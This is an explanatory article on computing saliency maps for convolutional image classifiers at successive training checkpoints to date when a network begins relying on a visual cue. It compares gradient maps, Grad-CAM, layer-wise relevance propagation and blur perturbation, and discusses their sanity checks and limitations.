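# Saliency maps across training: tracking when a convolutional network begins to use a visual cue

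## What is being tracked, and why training is worth watching

A saliency map is a grid of scores showing how much each part of a picture matters to one chosen output of a neural network. A map for the output "cat" might be bright over a cat's face and dark over the wall behind it. Researchers usually make these maps after training, to check which parts of the picture the network's answers depend on. Some instead make them at many points during training, always for the same pictures. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, describe the result as "a movie rather than a snapshot". The aim is to find out when the network came to depend on the face, or on something that merely tends to appear near cats.

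### Pictures, filters and scores

An image classifier receives a picture only as an array of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes those numbers in layers to produce an answer. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers known as weights. Each filter slides across the picture, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter three pixels wide and three high might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a blank wall, the products cancel out. Where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, the sum is large. The sums, arranged by position, form an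 activation map, in this case a map of the left-hand edges of bright things. The network then sets negative values to zero and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer's filters slide over the resulting maps, so they can respond to combinations of patterns that earlier ones detected. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), second-layer filters responded to corners and some fourth-layer filters to dog faces.

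The last layers combine all this into one score per class. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a cat score of 3 and a dog score of 1, the probability of "cat" is 88%. If the dog score drops to −1, that probability rises to 98%, although the cat score has not changed. Saliency maps usually start from the scores because a class's probability can change in this way without any change in its own score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using scores to synthesise pictures of a class, and it computes its saliency maps from the scores too.

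### Training, cues and shortcuts

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. The loss measures how wrong the answers are. For classifiers it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which is about 0.13 for a probability of 88% and about 2.1 for 12%. For every weight, a calculation that runs backwards through the layers finds how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of pictures. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million pictures in batches of 128, which makes roughly 10,000 steps per epoch, and stopped after 70 epochs. A program that learns a video game has no fixed set of pictures, so there an epoch is just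 an agreed number of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Anyone can load it later as a complete network and run it on any picture.

This procedure doesn't specify which property of the picture the network should base its answer on. A cue is any property of the image that carries information about the right answer, such as the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur, or even a sofa if the cats in the training photographs tend to lie on sofas. A feature is something the network computes from the picture and uses, and it may or may not match a cue that a person would name. Usage varies, however. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) use "feature" for a property of the input that takes exactly as many values as there are classes, such as colour in a two-class task where every digit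 is either red or green.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows well only when they stand on grass. Li and colleagues compare this definition with two others, one that counts any cue whose link to the label is not causal and one that counts any cue that is brittle under adversarial changes to the image. They then propose their own measure, "shortcut bias". For the coloured digits, it uses pairs of images that differ in colour but belong to the same class, and pairs that share a colour but belong to different classes, to measure how far the network's answers follow colour rather than the true labels. It is 1 for a network that follows colour alone and 0 for one that is always right. Since the measure depends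 on the network's answers, a cue can count as a shortcut at one checkpoint but not at a later one.

### A cat at epochs 0, 2 and 20

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs and sets aside a few pictures, called probe images, for computing saliency maps at every checkpoint. One of them shows a tabby on a sofa, wearing a collar with a bell. At epoch 0, before any training, the classifier is right half the time, and the map for "cat" is scattered specks with no clear centre. By epoch 2, accuracy is 75%, and a broad bright region covers the cat and much of the cushion under it. By epoch 20, accuracy is 95%, and the bright region has shrunk to a small patch over the face and throat.

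Three such maps fit more than one account of training. The most natural is that the network had learned nothing at first, then learned to locate the cat, then learned to tell cats from dogs by the face. Calling the bright area the network's "attention" makes this account more persuasive. (This loose use of the word does not refer to the attention layers of transformers, another family of networks.) The account may be right, but the patch at epoch 20 includes the bell, and if many of the training cats wore bells and few of the dogs did, the bell alone could produce it. The glow on the cushion might come from a sofa shortcut that later training removed, or from a map too coarse to follow the cat's outline. There are also no maps from between epochs 2 and 20.

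The story runs together three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The cat score depends on this region of the picture.
2. The network uses this cue, for example the shape of the face.
3. The network began to use the cue at about this time.

A map comes closest to measuring dependence on a region. In Simonyan and colleagues' method, a pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the class score a lot. Zeiler and Fergus checked dependence more directly by sliding a grey square over the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. If covering the tabby's face lowers the cat score far more than covering an equal area of wall, the score depends on the face region, at least for this picture and this checkpoint. This check can still mislead a little, because the grey square adds its own colour and edges to the picture, as Greydanus,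 Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

A saliency map can mark a place that matters to a network without showing which cue the network uses there, because one place can hold many properties. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that learned to run a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were following the smell of the paint. A perfect record of which walls mattered to them would not have revealed this, since the colour and the smell were on the same wall. The same paper describes a neural network trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always top right or bottom left, the moons were in the other two corners, and the stars were larger, so position, shape and a count of white pixels all gave the right answer. The network used position. (It was fully connected,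 and according to the paper a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut.) A map that highlighted the star would fit all three rules. Telling them apart takes an intervention, a deliberate change such as moving the star to another corner, and enough pictures to establish that the answer follows the cue in general.

Dating when the network begins to use a cue requires the same evidence at several checkpoints, including early ones where the intervention makes no difference. If the tabby's face is dark in an early map, the network may be ignoring it, or the map may be too noisy to show a weak dependence. The date can't be more precise than the spacing between checkpoints, which leaves a gap of eighteen epochs in the example. It also applies only to that run. With different random starting weights, the face might become bright in the maps at epoch 6 or not at all, so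 a general claim about when such networks begin to use a cue requires several runs.

### Why accuracy and loss cannot answer the question

Punjabi and Katsaggelos observe in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (2017) that people have mostly monitored training through loss and accuracy. Both are exact and easy to compute, but neither shows what in the image led to a right answer. Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and that 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs are on sofas. A network that answers "cat" whenever there is a sofa, and "dog" otherwise, is right 90% of the time. It does equally well on a test set held out from the same collection, so the test does not reveal that it relies on sofas. If the same animals were photographed in a field, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

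Gradient descent favours any cue that lowers the loss, and both the sofa and the ears lower it. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that spurious cues can speed up learning by supplying an easy signal, so a fast early rise in accuracy is a poor sign of sound progress.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can also rely on different cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that were about equally good at recognising horses (average precision 80.45% and 81.60%) and found that one relied mainly on a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. That difference may be unsurprising, since the classifiers were of different kinds. But *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020)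 found such differences between runs of the same procedure. It calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could end up with distinct shortcuts.

In a larger study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks on medical images. They trained fifty for each pairing of a dataset with a network design, and within each fifty they varied only the random starting weights of the last layer. A statistical test on accuracy distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on which of the fifty networks was used was 1.2% in one pairing and 50% in another. Accuracy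 therefore leaves much undetermined about how a network arrives at its answers, although these disagreements do not prove that the networks relied on different cues, since a small difference in weights could change the answer on a borderline image.

A second test set without the cue is a simpler check for a known shortcut than saliency. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it rose together for a long time before they diverged. Where such a test set exists, it is better evidence of harm than any map. But someone has to suspect the cue to remove it, and a map can point to a cue that nobody suspected. The tag on the horse photographs was in a standard dataset for almost a decade before anyone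 noticed it.

### What a date is good for

The most obvious use is to catch a shortcut while it is still easy to change course. A team that finds its classifier depending on sofas at epoch 2 can collect photos of cats in other places. How urgent this is depends on what further training would do, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the spurious feature competes with the sound one and eventually suppresses it. With Li and colleagues' coloured digits, the network relied mainly on colour at first and on the digit itself later, so anyone who abandoned the run at the first sign of colour would have acted on a false alarm. Monin adds that detecting when a network has started to use a spurious feature does not tell you when the damage will appear.

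A record of training may also help in choosing when to stop. Zeiler and Fergus visualized individual features at epochs from 1 to 64. Features in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, but those in the upper layers took 40 or 50, which they saw as a reason to train until the network had fully converged. Punjabi and Katsaggelos concluded that features can keep growing more complex after accuracy levels off. Neither study used saliency maps of a class score, so both support a stopping rule based on such maps only by analogy.

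A series of saliency maps can help locate a fault in a program that plays games. A program that keeps missing the ball may have filters that hardly respond to the ball, or it may respond to the ball and choose the wrong move. Its score is poor in either case, and Greydanus and colleagues complain that reward curves treat the program as a black box. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that maps made over the course of training can distinguish the two failures. If the ball is bright on the maps but the play is still bad, the fault is probably in the later layers, which turn what the filters detect into a choice of move. The filters are the first place to look if the ball stays dark.

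### Saliency and activation maximisation

Gradients can also produce another kind of picture, through activation maximisation, that is easy to confuse with a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues presented the two side by side. A saliency map keeps the weights and the photograph fixed and shows which pixels the class score is most sensitive to. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed but starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the score of a chosen class or the activity of a chosen unit, with a penalty or some smoothing to keep the picture from turning into noise. The result is a synthetic image. In *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, a Stanford lecture, Katanforoosh explains the difference through a zoo that has bought an animal classifier. The keepers can use a saliency map to see which part of a photograph led to the answer "dog", and activation maximisation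 to see what the network has learned to recognise as a dog.

Researchers have made series of both. Punjabi and Katsaggelos ran activation maximisation at successive epochs on a network that sorted tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers, and some pink shapes had appeared in the flamingo image by epoch 4. If the same method had produced a cushion-like texture in the "cat" image at epoch 2 for the cats and dogs, it would have shown that such a texture raises the cat score. It would not have shown whether the network relied on that texture for the tabby, which also had ears and whiskers to go on. A bright cushion in the tabby's saliency map, by contrast, is evidence about that one photograph and not about sofas in general. Gradient maps are also faster to compute. Each needs a single backward pass through the network, whereas each of Punjabi and Katsaggelos's images took two and a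 half minutes, so it is practical to compute gradient maps for hundreds of probe images at every checkpoint.

Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of features lie between the two methods. Like a saliency map, they start from a real photograph, but they trace the activity of a unit inside the network instead of a class score. For each epoch, Zeiler and Fergus chose the photograph that activated the unit most, so some of the sudden jumps in their series come from a change of photograph. In a series that uses fixed probe images, any change in the map comes from a change in the weights.

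## How the maps are computed, and what they show before any learning

The most important methods for following a convolutional network through training are gradient maps, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and blur perturbation. They define importance to the output differently, so the same change in the weights can greatly alter one kind of map and barely affect another.

### Gradient maps

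Simonyan and colleagues start from a case where importance is easy to read off. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but for pictures very close to a given picture I₀ it behaves roughly like one:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w holds one number for each pixel and colour, the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. The backward calculation that finds how the loss depends on the weights can also find w, if it continues down to the pixels. A colour picture gives three numbers per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute size:

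M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

The map is therefore as detailed as the picture, but it drops the sign of each pixel's effect, so a pixel that would raise the cat score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. The published maps are also smoother than a map from a single calculation, because Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture.

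A training series gives a further reason to start from the score instead of the probability. In the lecture notes *Saliency Maps*, Sankaran (2026) points out that the gradients of the softmax vanish when a network is very confident, even at important pixels. With two classes, raising the cat score by 0.1 adds about one percentage point to a cat probability of 88%, but less than 0.2 percentage points to one of 98%. Maps made from probabilities would therefore fade as training succeeded, unless someone rescaled each one.

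People often complain that gradient maps are hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the kind of change a derivative describes, which may not correspond to any realistic picture. For example, the pixels of a ball might each become slightly brighter or darker in an unrelated pattern.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward calculation at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose this layer because its filters respond to parts of objects and its activation maps still preserve where those parts are. The later, fully connected layers lose that spatial information.

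The method first gives each activation map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class. Negative totals probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes covered more than the desired object.

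In VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a step of 16 pixels. This is fine enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but may well be too coarse to separate the tabby's throat from the bell on its collar.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. For the class that VGG-16 ranked first, the error was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM also highlighted regions similar to those found by covering parts of the picture, with a small fraction of the computation. However, a map that covers the object well doesn't necessarily show what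 the network uses, because a network might recognize a cat from the sofa it is on, in which case an accurate map should highlight the sofa and not the cat.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the pixels, one layer at a time. A neuron with activation hⱼ, connected by the weight wᵢⱼ to neuron i in the next layer, contributes wᵢⱼhⱼ to that neuron. In the basic rule, known as the z-rule, neuron i passes its relevance Rᵢ back in proportion to these contributions:

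Rⱼ = Σᵢ [wᵢⱼhⱼ / Σₖ wᵢₖhₖ] Rᵢ

Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 4, 1 and −2, which add up to 3, and its relevance is also 3. The z-rule passes back 4, 1 and −2. A popular alternative, the z⁺-rule, ignores negative contributions and splits the 3 in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives 2.4, 0.6 and 0. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, where α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, it passes back 4.8, 1.2 and −3. The total is 3 in every case, but the maps can look very different, so a description of an LRP map is incomplete without the rule.

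In networks made only of ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers without bias terms, the z-rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input, pixel by pixel. The results of the other rules don't match any derivative of the network.

### Blur perturbation

Greydanus and colleagues measure the effect of an actual change to the picture. They blend a game frame I with a blurred copy A of the same frame:

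Φ(I, i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The products are taken pixel by pixel. M is a Gaussian mask centred on position (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and the blur that produces A has a standard deviation of 3. The frame stays sharp except around (i, j). If the ball is there, it smears and its position becomes less certain. Blurring avoids the hard edges that a grey square would add.

The saliency of the position is half the squared change in the network's action scores, added up over the actions:

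S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

If blurring the ball changes three action scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0.5, the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 0.25), or 0.625. As with classifiers, these are the scores before the softmax. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from them than from the probabilities. Their networks also have a critic, an output that estimates future reward, and a second map records half the squared change in that estimate. The two maps can be bright in quite different places.

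Because of how the blur works, a dark region does not always mean that the network ignores that part of the image. Blurring an evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged, so the middle of a large blank wall scores zero for every network, trained or not. The method also blurs only the current frame. These networks have a memory, so one that has computed the ball's path from earlier frames might depend on the ball even when its current position is dark on the map.

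The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes one forward pass for each of 256 blurred frames and one for the original. For 100 probe frames at 50 checkpoints, that is nearly 1.3 million forward passes. Gradient maps for the same series would need 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

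| Method | Work per picture | Finest detail | What a bright area means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel | A tiny change here would move the score a lot |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | One cell of the last convolutional layer | Filters that on average raise the score are active here |
| LRP | One forward pass and one backward pass with altered rules | One pixel | The rule assigns much of the score to this place |
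| Blur perturbation | One forward pass per position, plus one | Roughly the width of the blur | Blurring this place changes the outputs |

### Two inputs and two rankings

These definitions disagree even for a simple function of two inputs, such as f = 2a + 0.5b at a = 0.1 and b = 1, where the output is 0.7.

The gradient is 2 for a and 0.5 for b, so a gradient map ranks a first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.2 for a and 0.5 for b, which ranks b first. Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the output by these same amounts, and LRP's z-rule also assigns them. Half the squared change, the formula that Greydanus and colleagues use, would widen the relative gap, giving 0.02 for a and 0.125 for b.

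Both rankings are right. The gradient measures how much a small change in each input would move the output, while the product measures how much each input contributes to the present output, compared with an input of zero. Choosing a baseline other than zero can reverse the ranking again. If the natural resting value of b were 0.8, replacing b with that value would lower the output by only 0.1, less than the 0.2 lost by setting a to zero. Sankaran notes that gradient times input always gives zero to a pixel whose value is zero. If black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white court gets a score of zero, however closely the network follows it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of saliency methods to such unstated choices, and to using a method for a question it was not designed to answer.

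The choice of method can also change the estimate of when a function began to rely mainly on a given input. Suppose the weight on a starts at 0 and grows by 1 every epoch, while the weight on b stays at 0.5. The gradient ranks a first from epoch 1, but gradient times input does so only from epoch 6, when a's contribution reaches 0.6. The two methods therefore give dates five epochs apart for the same weights.

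### Maps from random weights

Any claim that a saliency map changed during training requires a map from the untrained network as a baseline. For example, a bright ball on the map of a game at checkpoint 10 is a sign of learning only if the ball was darker at checkpoint 0, when the weights were random.

Much of what is known about such maps comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested whether popular methods depend on what a network has learned at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and compared the maps for the same pictures before and after. In the main version, they started at the output and worked down through the layers. For Inception v3, another photograph classifier, this took 17 stages, after which the network was in effect back at checkpoint zero. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving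 the others intact.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only have memorised these labels, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

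The similarity measures included rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels, and SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both the randomised-weights and shuffled-labels tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, and it is popular because its maps are crisp. Neither guided backpropagation nor Guided Grad-CAM, its product with Grad-CAM, changed much when the weights were randomised. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation did change visibly, but it still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

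Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code for guided backpropagation had kept its maps the same when the early layers were randomised. Their own implementation still gave the same map when they randomised the last layer. That layer turns features into class scores, so the basic finding still held.

Gradient times input had a mixed result. As soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the signs scrambled and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero. When they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and the bird in their example was still recognisable after several blocks of the network were random. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's outlines show through whatever the gradient is. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the similarity metric. On SSIM, its maps from Inception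 v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Even with random weights, a plain gradient map can show the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions that pass the ReLU. The filter described earlier has −1 down the left column and 1 down the right, so its weights cancel out in a flat area and the gradient is zero. Near an edge the filter responds to, only some positions pass the ReLU, so the weights don't fully cancel and the edge shows up in the map. With other weights, the gradient in a flat area may not be zero, but it is uniform, and edges still stand out. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks. If it does, a small ball on a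 plain background could be visible in the map before training begins.

In two recent examples, maps from randomised networks correlated with maps from trained ones. Sankaran computed integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the picture, for a photograph of a cockatoo. The absolute values had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the original map after he randomised the last block of a ResNet18 classifier, and 0.51 after he randomised all the convolutional blocks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that looks for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. On 100 photographs, its masks from trained and fully random networks had an average correlation of 0.28, although the selected regions barely overlapped. A correlation of 0.3 or even 0.5 between an early map and the final one may therefore reflect no learning. The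 appropriate baseline is the correlation between the map at checkpoint zero and the final map, computed with the same method and pictures.

None of these studies ran the randomisation test on the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. But blurring can change an untrained network's outputs only where it alters the pixels, and it alters small objects and edges most, so this method also favours the ball before any learning.

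### LRP rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomisation test to LRP and related methods, and most of them did poorly. On VGG-16, maps made with the z⁺-rule kept nearly the same structure even after random weights had replaced the trained ones in several of the later layers. The maps also barely depended on the class. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

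This happens because the z⁺-rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix that gives the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top. Only the pattern's overall scale still varies, and rescaling the map for display removes that variation.

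A toy network with two neurons per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts on the right, the figures are reversed. After three layers, the split barely depends on where the relevance started, even though that starting point is what distinguishes "cat" from "dog".

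The z-rule avoids this convergence because its negative numbers let relevance cancel as well as mix. The αβ-rule also has negative numbers, but in the experiments it still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Much larger values prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. Many users now combine the rules, applying the z-rule to the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this combination made the maps change under randomisation, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas. The fine detail within those areas stayed the same.

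Over training, z⁺ maps therefore mainly record changes in the earlier layers. A network could switch from relying on the bell to relying on the face through changes in its last layer alone, and the maps might stay the same. They might still suit someone who wants to know only whether the early filters respond to the ball. This insensitivity to later layers is one possible reason to expect disagreements like the one between LRP and gradient maps in Breakout, although it applies only to some rules.

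*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more charitable account of these methods, arguing that their maps represent the input information that goes into a decision and should not be read as a score for each input. This would help explain why the methods have exposed spurious cues in practice despite failing the tests. If a map highlights a copyright tag, it can show that information from the tag gets through the early layers, even if it is poor evidence about which class the tag supports.

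### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounded the results of these tests. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network that responds to anything will respond to the digit, and a trained network should use the digit too. The two networks' maps may then agree even if the saliency method works perfectly.

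To separate the two cases, they built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant object and differed clearly from the maps of a random network, so guided backpropagation passes this test.

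Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they object that the test is easy to pass on some tasks and misleading on others. Adebayo and colleagues' result on ordinary photographs is still a warning, because many probe images are ordinary photographs with a single object in the centre. I think the probe images for a training series should contain at least one conspicuous object that the network has no reason to use. If the ball and an irrelevant flashing light are equally bright in the map at checkpoint 0 and only the ball is bright at checkpoint 10, the contrast is stronger evidence that the network has begun to use the ball than the ball's brightness alone.

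Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is that randomisation tests can favour noisy maps. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two unrelated patterns of random specks score near zero. In a randomisation test, that counts as the best possible result, even though a map of random specks is useless. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do so well.

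The other problem is that much of what determines the map can survive when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is five times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. When the first group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the second group's contribution is larger only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output, in which case the map should hardly change either.

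Binder and colleagues support this with a different kind of test on 1,000 photographs. They blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that blurring patches creates unnatural pictures, so this test is also imperfect. They advise using randomisation only to establish whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

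At checkpoint zero, the lower layers are random too, so learned features can't justify a resemblance between the maps. But the noise problem still applies in full. When a gradient map goes from one pattern of specks to another, SSIM measures a large change, even though the network may have learned nothing about the ball.

Researchers still use the test but give it less weight than they once did. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the established measures, along with a later version that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the result more stable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new family of LRP maps but cites its known shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic.

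### Grad-CAM over regions the network cannot use

Grad-CAM can highlight regions that don't affect the output, even though it does well in the randomisation tests. Its first formula averages the gradients across each activation map, which gives the map one weight for the whole picture. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 in each of four cells, but the later layers use only the upper two. The gradients are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so Grad-CAM gives all four cells a score of 0.4, including the two that have no effect on the output.

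Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that this happens in an untrained network. Theirs has one convolutional layer with V filters, a pooling layer and one linear layer, and they set to zero every weight that connects the lower half of the activation maps to the output. The other weights are random, with variance τ². For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position satisfies

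E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

h and w are the height and width of the activation maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch the filter covers. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not entirely black, including in the half that cannot affect the output.

This network has no bias terms, so in a game with a white ball on a black court, an all-black patch produces no activation and scores exactly zero. The expected score around the ball is positive. Averaged over random initializations, Grad-CAM would therefore highlight the ball before any training. The theorem covers only this simple network, but it shows that an untrained Grad-CAM map need not be blank or evenly spread.

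Taimeskhanov and colleagues then checked whether the effect persists after training. They built a version of VGG-16 in which the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row photograph, 24% of its area, could not influence the output. They trained it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and its top prediction was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. They assembled one set from pieces of real photographs and made the other with an image generator.

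They divided the strength of the map in the hidden strip by the strength of the whole map, measuring strength as the square root of the summed squared scores. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the first set and 21.6% on the second. Because of the squaring, these figures are not shares of the total brightness, and a perfectly even map would score 49%. Grad-CAM therefore favoured the visible part, but it still placed a clear signal in the hidden strip, where there should have been none. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell before adding them up, scored zero on both sets. Its maps were enlarged in the same way, so the error comes from Grad-CAM's averaging, not from the coarse grid. HiResCAM looks like the safer choice for a training series on a network with fully connected layers.

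### Scoring methods on real checkpoints

Random weights are an extreme comparison, and most checkpoints in a training series fall between them and the final network. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, question whether anyone can predict how a map should respond to artificially scrambled weights, and use checkpoints from ordinary training instead.

Their score combines two quantities. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps of a picture and an altered copy, for alterations such as mirroring or a change of contrast that leave the predicted class the same. (They reverse the mirroring before the comparison.) Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases where the predicted class differs, either because the alteration changed it or because the map comes from an earlier checkpoint. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

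COSE = 2 × sensitivity × consistency / (sensitivity + consistency)

A method that scores 0.9 on either sensitivity or consistency and 0.1 on the other gets a combined score of only 18%. This partly addresses Binder and colleagues' point about noise, because a map of unstable specks would gain on sensitivity but lose on consistency.

Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five sets of pictures, using convolutional networks and transformers. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. The seven methods did not include plain gradient maps, LRP or the blur method. The most similar to plain gradient maps was SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture and scored 57.9%. Grad-CAM's lead was less secure on the convolutional network ResNet50, where it scored 44.0% on photographs of 200 bird species, against 60.1% for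 integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues attribute its poor performance on the bird photographs to its broad bright areas, which can hide small differences.

They also compared the map at each checkpoint with the final map. Similarity to the final map rose with test accuracy for Grad-CAM and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one picture. This is reassuring about the general trend, although Grad-CAM maps can still change sharply from one checkpoint to the next. It does not establish that the maps follow the right cue, because nobody knew independently whether the networks used any given cue. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' hidden strip provides that knowledge for one region, and Grad-CAM did poorly there.

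COSE also misses changes of cue that leave the network's classification the same, a case of particular interest for shortcuts. Its sensitivity term includes an earlier checkpoint only for pictures that the checkpoint and the final network classify differently. If a network recognises the tabby by its bell at epoch 5 and by its face at epoch 20, and classifies it as a cat both times, the change of cue does not affect the score.

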